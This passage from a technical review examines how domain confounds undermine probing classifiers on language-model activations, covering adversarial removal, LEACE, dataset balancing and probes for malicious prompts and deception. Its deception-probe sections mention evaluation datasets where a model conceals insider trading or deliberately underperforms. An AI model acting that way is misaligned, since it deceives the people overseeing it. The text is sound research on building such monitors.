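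They had no topic labels, so they estimated topics from the vocabulary. They calculated a smoothed log-odds score for each word and language, and converted these scores into word probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's words gave a distribution over the ten languages. A Swede's post about Warsaw, for example, might come out as 80% "Polish" in topic. The training then had four steps:

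1. Train the encoder and the classifier to predict the native language.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train an adversary to predict the topic distribution.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier again, so that the classifier predicts the language but the adversary gives every topic the same probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new adversary each time.

A single adversary wasn't enough to remove the topic information. After step 3, it gave every topic the same probability, but once retrained it could predict the topics accurately again, because the encoder had kept the information in a different form. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and trained the encoder against a randomly chosen one at each update.

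They also tested the method on essays by native speakers of 11 languages, holding out each of eight essay prompts in turn. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 9% on the essays and 10% on Reddit.

| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, held-out prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
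| Adversarial, topics from log-odds | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial, topics from a standard topic model | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Logistic regression on style features | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |

Gradient reversal is a more common form of adversarial training that updates the encoder and the adversary together. It failed almost completely on the essays, and Kumar, Wintner and colleagues describe it as unstable and sensitive to its settings.

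They conclude that their own method generalises better. On the essays, it gained 2.1 points on held-out prompts and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit, however, it did worse than standard training on both held-out and familiar forums.

Another of their tests suggests why. When they masked the 20 most topical words in posts from the other forums, the standard classifier's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 21.0%, while the adversarial one's fell only from 22.9% to 21.6%. The adversarial classifier therefore relied less on these words. But the words were useful in those forums too, presumably because Swedes also mention Sweden there. Adversarial training discourages every feature that predicts the topic, including those that would have worked in a new domain. It also didn't remove every topical feature, since "greece" and "finland" were still among the classifier's most influential words.

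In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma show that an adversary's failure to predict the unwanted property doesn't prove that the property is gone. They prove that training can favor a representation that still depends on the property over one that doesn't, because the adversary does equally badly on both but the first gives the main classifier a larger margin.

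They then trained classifiers to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so negation was the unwanted property. Adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on negation but didn't eliminate it. On two Twitter datasets, where the unwanted properties were the author's gender and race, it made no significant difference. When they started with a classifier that didn't use negation, adversarial training made it start using negation.

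To measure this reliance, they compared accuracy on the examples that break the pattern with the accuracy of a classifier that had no pattern to learn. If the first is 60% and the second is 80%, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. A score of 0 means no reliance. The measure also needs examples that break the pattern, so it can't be used with single-class domains.

### Projection

Projection leaves the probe's training unchanged but first removes part of every activation. One version, iterative null-space projection, works as follows:

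1. Train a linear classifier to predict the domain from the activations.
2. Scale its weight vector to length 1 and call it u. Replace every activation h by h − (u·h)u, which removes everything along u.
3. Train a new domain classifier on the changed activations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when the classifier does no better than guessing, then fit the concept probe on what is left.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every domain has the same mean activation. The formula is

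h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the mean of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the domain, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the domain means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. With two domains, this removes a single direction. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the formula. A new domain may differ from the old ones along directions that the formula leaves in place.

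Both versions also have a problem when domain and label are associated. In the earlier example with two-number activations and a 90/10 split, the mean is (0.9, 1.5) for A and (0.1, −1.5) for B. The difference is (0.8, 3), which includes 0.8 of the concept vector (1, 0). Removing this direction therefore removes part of the concept and leaves part of the domain signal.

The table shows the effect on accuracy, with the same noise as before. The last row gives the accuracy after removing only the difference between domains among texts with the same label, which is (0, 3).

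| Correction before fitting the probe | Positives from A, negatives from B | Positives from B, negatives from A | All texts, 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear discriminant) | 93% | 18% | 56% |
| Equalise the domain means | 54% | 81% | 67% |
| Equalise the domain means within each class | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Equalising the overall means helps here but overcorrects. The probe now scores texts from A too low, so it does worst on the texts that follow the original pattern.

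He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If label and domain are associated, equalising the domains' mean activations leaves the domain linearly detectable within at least one class, unless it also removes all linear information about the label. They propose the correction in the last row, which removes at most two directions for two domains but requires texts from both classes in both domains.

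They tested it on image embeddings, in a study of privacy. In one test, classifiers had to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the property to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which such classifiers are known to use as a shortcut. A tube appeared in 1,423 of 19,237 images, and only 170 of the images with a tube showed no collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. They didn't test text, or whether the method helps a probe in new domains.

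If each class comes from its own domain, projecting out the domain also removes the concept. For example, if the urgent texts are exactly the hospital notes, giving the domains the same mean also gives the classes the same mean, so no linear probe can detect the label afterwards.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma raise another objection to iterative projection, which uses a probe to find the direction to remove. The probe can also give weight to features of the main task, so the first projection may mix these with the features of the unwanted property, and later projections can't undo this. Each further projection removes more of the activation, until nothing useful is left.

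To test this, they applied the method to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted property, so a correct removal should have left their accuracy unchanged. In one task, the classifier detected number words in synthetic sentences, and the method was meant to remove sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing, and it fell faster when length and label were more strongly correlated. Accuracy on the contradiction task also fell to guessing whenever the unwanted property and the label were correlated, and on the Twitter tasks it fell below 60%.

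Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When label and length agreed in 80% of the sentences, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The researchers kept the classifier fixed, so a probe retrained after each projection might do better.

This also weakens tests of whether a model uses a property, such as the one by Elazar and colleagues. If deleting a direction makes a model perform worse, the cause may be the loss of other features that the probe had mixed in with the property.

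### Seven corrections for malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* evaluates seven corrections for probes that detect malicious prompts, holding out each dataset in turn. Fomin tested the first six corrections in the table on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Correction | Change in average held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
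| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to closing the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets. The comparison is rough, because Fomin reports the gap as 8.4 points of AUC but appears to report the effects of the corrections in points of accuracy. The gain from adversarial training was small and unreliable. Accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset and fell by 9 on another, and Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across repeated training runs.

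Most of the weighting schemes changed only how much each dataset or kind of attack counted, so they didn't make dataset and label independent. Balancing the classes within each dataset comes closest to the reweighting formula, but it could correct only six of the 17 datasets, because the other 11 contain a single class.

Removing the 16 dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. If the average counts every text equally, the gain on LLMail alone raised it by about two points, so accuracy on the rest of the benchmark must have fallen by about four. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by 0.02 points, so the loss was specific to the dataset directions. LLMail and InjecAgent contain only malicious texts, so a shift in all of a dataset's scores may explain part of these large changes.

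Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset and malice partly overlap, so removing one damages the other. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and notes that his search for good settings wasn't exhaustive. The results also come from a single benchmark.

The overlap may come partly from that benchmark. In the additive model, the concept vector is part of the mean activation of an entirely malicious dataset but not of an entirely benign one. Directions that distinguish these datasets will therefore include some of the concept, even if the model represents malice and source separately. Fomin could test this by finding dataset directions separately within the malicious texts and within the benign texts, and removing only those. This should remove less of the concept, but it would leave any feature that all the malicious datasets share.

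### Choosing which directions to keep

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, selected directions to keep rather than remove. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on 231 role-play responses and tested the probes on other datasets, including one where the model decides whether to report that it used insider information and one where it deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

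They first calculated the principal components of the role-play activations, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then searched the first 100, repeatedly adding the component that most improved the AUC on the target dataset, until no component raised it by more than 0.001. At every step, they refitted the probe on the role-play data and used the target labels only to choose components. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target.

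| Probe | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The second row shows that the role-play data can support a probe that works well on either target. The ordinary probe did badly because it also gave weight to directions that didn't transfer. By contrast, Fomin's results might suggest that the useful signal can't be separated from the source.

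However, the search requires labels for the new domain, because it scores each candidate component by how well the resulting probe matches them. A researcher who has these labels can train on them directly, which gave slightly better results in both cases. Yoo and Skapars tested each selection on target texts that they had left out of the search, but these came from the same dataset, so the chosen components could still depend on that dataset's peculiarities. They describe the result as an upper bound on transfer.

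They also tried to find the right components using only the role-play data, but those with the most weight in the original probe transferred no better than the full activations. The best components also differed between targets. Searching each full target dataset produced lists of 13, 7 and 15 components for three targets. Only five components appeared on two lists, and none appeared on all three. Random lists of these lengths would share about four on average, so there is little sign of one set of components that works for deception in general.

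The third row of the table is more relevant to a researcher without target labels. A language model read the role-play texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, and rated how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components rated highest in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the first two rows for insider trading, but only 25% for deliberate underperformance. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one small training set. Yoo and Skapars compared the 19 components with the 19 that vary most and with the other 81, but a comparison with random sets of 19 would better show how much the ratings contributed.

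### Which faults need new texts

For someone building a dataset, the main question is whether the existing texts include examples that break the pattern.

| Fault | Possible repair with the existing texts | When new texts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Every domain has both classes, but in different proportions | Reweight the texts, or equalise the domain means within each class | One of the groups has only a handful of texts |
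| Some domains have only one class | Leave those domains out | Too few domains have both classes |
| All the texts come from one domain | None | Always |
| An added template predicts the label | Delete the template, if the text makes sense without it | The pattern runs through the text itself |
| Nobody recorded the domains | Estimate them from the vocabulary, then check the labels in each | The check finds a missing class |

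Adding a few texts to the smallest groups can greatly increase the effective sample size. In the dataset with a 90/10 split, the effective sample size was 360. Adding 200 texts in the same proportions would raise it to 432, while adding 100 to each of the two small groups would raise it to 900. If the researcher has only 500 urgent hospital notes and 500 calm recipes, reweighting is impossible. Adding 50 calm hospital notes and 50 urgent recipes would make it possible, with an effective sample size of about 364.

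Kumar, Tan and Sharma also suggest adding new texts instead of removing the signal. For each training text, someone writes a version that breaks the unwanted correlation but keeps the rest of the meaning, and the classifier learns to represent the original and the new version alike. They warn that the result depends on how varied the new versions are. Fifty calm hospital notes that all describe routine check-ups would fill the empty group, but the probe could learn to recognise check-ups.

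## When is domain vocabulary a legitimate part of the concept?

A word tied to one domain is sometimes a good sign of the concept, although requiring several domains assumes it is a poor one. "Stat" may be an excellent sign of urgency within one hospital, and nobody can give dangerous chemistry advice without mentioning chemicals. In this section, "domain" means a subject or a place of use, such as one hospital, unless stated otherwise.

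### A detector for one place

Suppose a hospital wants a probe to detect urgency only in its own notes. If staff write "stat" on most urgent notes and rarely on others, a probe that ignores the word loses useful evidence. Adding bank chats and rescue radio to the training data could make the probe less accurate on the hospital's notes.

Some medical researchers defend this position for clinical prediction models. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that a model whose inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care "will not (and perhaps should not) generalize". They would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the differences in patients, care and record-keeping. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning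 models in healthcare* reports that simpler models trained only on local data often predicted outcomes in intensive care better than complex models trained elsewhere. But Nigam Shah, who co-wrote the first paper, says in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone.

A probe meant only for a hospital can use the hospital's wording for urgency, but its dataset still needs both urgent and calm notes from that hospital. A probe trained on urgent hospital notes and calm recipes would be useless even there. The researcher can leave out other domains if she limits her claims to the hospital.

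| | "This detector works here" | "The language model represents urgency" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to test on | A random sample of this hospital's notes | Domains left out of training, with both classes in each |
| Words such as "stat" | Acceptable while staff keep using them | An alternative explanation to rule out |
| Evidence against the claim | Too many missed notes or false alarms at the chosen threshold | No advantage over word counts when the wording is new or misleading |
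| When to repeat the test | When staff, forms or habits change | When the language model changes |

For the local claim, Youssef and colleagues recommend testing a model at each site before use and again at intervals. They suggest first running it in silent mode, where staff record its output without acting on it and compare it with what happened. The sample has to be large if urgent notes are rare. If 2% of notes are urgent, 1,000 random notes will contain about 20 urgent ones. A probe that finds 18 of those 20 has a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval of 70–97%. With 10,000 notes, the interval for the same rate would be 85–93%.

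The claim about the language model needs evidence of what the probe responds to. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the ward named in a note, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, such as replacing "has stopped responding" with "has stopped coughing". A local detector can pass its own test and fail both of these, which is a problem only if someone presents the detector as evidence about the language model or moves it to another hospital. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* likewise recommends matching validation to the intended use, with tests at other institutions particularly important for a model meant to work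 beyond its own site.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for film reviews in *Competency Problems*. "Amazing" usually occurs in positive reviews, so a system that only has to sort reviews should use it. But they argue that a test of whether a machine understands language has to remove this association, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated. In such a test, no single word should predict the label, so with two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 whichever word the text contains.

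Few datasets meet this standard. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who thinks of texts at random but discards some that combine a word with the "wrong" label. If the writer discards a proportion r of them, the word's share of expected labels becomes 1/(2 − r), which is 60% when r is one third. Collecting more texts this way leaves the share at 60% and makes it easier to detect. Their test statistic is

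z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n),

where n is the number of texts with the word and p̂ is the share with the expected label. For a share of 60%, z is 2 with 100 texts and 6.3 with 1,000. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, even "for" and "to" were associated with a label.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this standard mixes up two properties. A word is uninformative if it doesn't predict the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word leaves the label unchanged. Neither property implies the other, as restaurant reviews can show:

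- Suppose 40% of reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. "Pizza" then predicts praise 80% of the time. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive, so the label is invariant to the food.
- Suppose "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. No single word predicts the label, but replacing any one of them with its opposite reverses it.

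Eisenstein concludes that researchers should focus on removing associations with features that can change without changing the label, and that they can identify these features only from knowledge of the task. For example, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who the actors are, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

A multi-domain dataset promotes invariance. Crossing food with sentiment makes all four combinations in the first example equally common, so "pizza" no longer predicts praise but "delicious" still does. Likewise, after crossing subject with urgency, "patient" no longer predicts urgency but "immediately" still does. "Immediately" is useful to a probe that has to work in new domains because people use it to express urgency in all of them, although it would also be an artefact by Gardner and colleagues' standard. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) applies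 the same principle, learning only relationships that hold in every environment, and notes that text already comes in separate environments such as encyclopedias, news and social media.

Anyone who balances every word would also have reason to balance phrases. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a classifier can still memorise the pairs, and it may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would only move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They add that a word's usual implications are legitimate knowledge. For example, people are normally happy to receive a gift, so a reader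 should assume this unless the text suggests otherwise.

Gardner and colleagues' standard is more useful for test sets than for training sets. A researcher who claims that a probe detects more than alarming words needs some test texts in which those words don't predict urgency, but she doesn't need to remove every informative word from the training data.

### Concepts that occur in only one subject

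Some concepts can't be paired with every subject. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for dangerous chemistry advice, meaning text that would help someone make a poisonous or explosive substance. A dataset that paired this concept with every subject would need dangerous chemistry advice in recipes, match reports and love poems. Such texts would be so odd that the probe might learn to detect their oddness instead.

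Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why this case differs from the hospital notes. They describe a feature by its probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in a text that has both the feature and the label. The second is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in a text that has neither. Both are close to zero for a director's name in a film review, so the name is irrelevant to the label. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for some labels but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the other words.

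Like "not", the name of a hazardous substance can be usually necessary for the label but rarely sufficient. Suppose the researcher replaces the name with that of a random substance in 100 dangerous texts, and 95 become harmless. She then inserts the original name into 100 harmless texts, and three become dangerous. The probability of necessity is 0.95 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.03. The probe should therefore use the name, but only in combination with other evidence. To train it to do so, she needs hard negatives from chemistry, such as the disposal instructions and the history in this table.

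| Text | Names a hazardous substance | Gives a procedure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for making a poisonous gas | Yes | Yes | Dangerous |
| Steps for disposing of old acid safely | Yes | Yes | Harmless |
| A history of gas warfare in 1915 | Yes | No | Harmless |
| A school experiment with salt crystals | No | Yes | Harmless |
| A bread recipe | No | Yes | Harmless |

If all the harmless texts are recipes, a probe that only recognises chemistry is 100% accurate. With hard negatives, meaning harmless texts about chemistry, its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe could still rely on the names of hazardous substances, unless those names are as common in the harmless texts as in the dangerous ones. If they are equally common, the probe has to use what the text would help someone do in order to do better than guessing.

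A few recipes are still useful if the probe will monitor all kinds of conversation. In the additive model, the difference between the chemistry and cookery signatures has a weight of 0.05 if recipes make up 5% of the harmless texts, and 1 if they make up all of them. The small weight is reasonable because ordinary recipes don't contain dangerous chemistry advice. If users start disguising dangerous requests as recipes or poems, such texts are no longer artificial, and the researcher should collect real examples.

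She can still vary everything except the subject. Exam questions, forum posts, laboratory protocols and chat requests can all contain both dangerous and harmless chemistry, so she can treat each genre as a domain and collect both kinds of example from it. The result would support a claim about dangerous chemistry advice, but a claim about danger in general would need examples from other subjects.

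Joshi and colleagues also show why she shouldn't try to remove chemistry from the activations. They fine-tuned a language model to classify sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and studied two features. One was an added "!!", which is irrelevant to the label. The other was the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first, which matters in combination with the sentences' meaning. They balanced the labels for each feature before training, then removed the feature by iterative projection. Removing "!!" barely affected accuracy, but removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the group they measured, the high-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

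Even when the labels were balanced so that word overlap didn't predict them, a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pairs require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires knowing synonyms, while working out that northern Canada is cold requires knowing facts about the world. A chemistry probe could similarly do worse on laboratory protocols than on forum posts without relying on a shortcut.

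After balancing, a linear classifier could still identify high-overlap pairs from the model's representation with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before. An easily readable domain in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the dataset is faulty. When a probe uses fixed activations, balancing can't make the domain harder to read from them, because it affects only the probe.

### One label for several concepts

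Poor transfer between domains can also mean that a word such as "deception" covers several different things. In that case, adding more domains won't produce one good probe, because the domains have too little in common.

Natarajan and colleagues tested this idea with separate probes for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery. Each probe's training instructions contrasted honesty with one type. The table compares the results on ten deception datasets.

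| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, with a general instruction to deceive | 0.689 | |
| One alternative probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

They chose the single alternative using 150 responses kept out of the final test. For the last row, they ran every type-specific probe on each dataset's labelled test responses and reported the highest score. The 0.108 is therefore the most that choosing among these probes could achieve. A monitor's operator doesn't have those labels and often doesn't know which type of deception to expect.

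The highest of many scores also includes some luck. The smallest dataset has 54 responses, half of them deceptive. On that dataset, the best of 16 unrelated probes that guessed at random would have an average AUC of about 0.64. The real effect is probably much smaller, since most of the datasets are larger and many of the probes give similar scores. The gain also varied between datasets. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which accounts for 30% of the average gain. On another dataset, it rose only from 0.984 to 0.985.

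Natarajan and colleagues also chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked the probes again on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice isn't mostly luck. They report its rank, but its AUC on the second half would give a fairer estimate of the gain. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The probe for the matching type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and was among the top three on eight, compared with about three by chance. They conclude that the ceiling may be reachable when the type of deception is known in advance. But the matching probe missed the top three on half of the datasets, so knowing the type doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

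A confounded dataset can also cause poor transfer. To distinguish this from a concept with several parts, the researcher can test the probe on each combination of deception type and subject and see which of the two affects transfer. The table shows invented AUCs for a probe trained on overt lies about medicine.

| Test texts | Several concepts | Probe tied to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Overt lies about medicine | 0.95 | 0.95 |
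| Overt lies about law | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Concealment in medicine | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Concealment in law | 0.59 | 0.57 |

If the probe transfers to the same type in another subject but not to another type in the same subject, the types probably differ in a way that affects the probe. If the reverse is true, it has probably learned something about medicine. The format and instructions should stay the same throughout, since a change in either could be mistaken for a change of type.

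Hard negatives from the training domain provide another check. A probe that has learned a shortcut will misclassify them because they break the pattern it relies on, while a probe that detects one real type of deception should classify them correctly and fail only on other types.

The standard probe's AUC of 0.374 suggests that both explanations apply to Natarajan and colleagues' results. With roughly 200 responses, this is about three standard errors below 0.5, so the probe had probably learned a feature that correlates negatively with deception on this dataset. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When the model answered truthfully anyway, the standard probe classified the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that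 the standard probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would be a confound between honesty and following instructions, which von Klinski and colleagues found in other deception probes.

If the concept has several parts, the researcher can label each part and train a separate probe for it. She may not need a probe for every type on a list. Six of the 16 type-specific probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave scores whose mean correlation was about 0.85 across all the test responses. These probes either detect much the same thing or share a shortcut. Each probe she keeps still needs examples of both classes from several domains.

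### One label with several definitions

Combined datasets may use different rules for assigning the same label, as the learner corpora do. A probe may then transfer poorly between datasets because they define the label differently. In the rest of this section, each source dataset counts as a domain.

*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) gives an example from probes that identify which social groups a text is about. Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, labels every mention of a group. Two hate-speech datasets, SBIC and ImplicitHate, label only the groups that hate speech targets. "My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner" would therefore be positive for "Muslim" in Jigsaw and negative in the other two.

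Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 comments mention Muslims, and 300 of those are hateful towards them. A probe that detects mentions perfectly has an accuracy of 100% under Jigsaw's rule. Under the other rule, the same probe makes 700 false alarms on the same comments, and its accuracy is 65%. If it gives all mentions the same score, its AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.79.

Schröder and colleagues found that probes for some groups did well on one dataset and much worse on another, with no obvious pattern. They suspect that each dataset's own labelling rules may have hidden any pattern. They didn't relabel the texts to test this, and the datasets also differ in size, genre and choice of groups. Their transfer results compare linear probes with small neural networks, so we can't tell from those results how much accuracy either kind of probe lost on a new dataset.

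You can't tell from label counts alone whether two datasets define a concept differently. If 50% of the texts in one dataset are positive and 15% in another, the first may contain more hate speech or may use a broader definition of it. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* makes this point about medical data, where the distributions of inputs or outcomes alone aren't enough to tell whether a shift comes from measurement error or from bias. Crossing labels with datasets, so that each dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, doesn't solve this, because the datasets can still define "positive" differently. The probe then learns a compromise between the definitions.

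This is an objection to merging labels without reading the annotation instructions, not to using several domains. A researcher with only Jigsaw would not notice that her probe detects mentions of a group instead of hate. With several datasets, she can have the same annotators relabel a sample from each, marking separately whether each text mentions the group and whether it attacks the group. She can then train a probe for each label.
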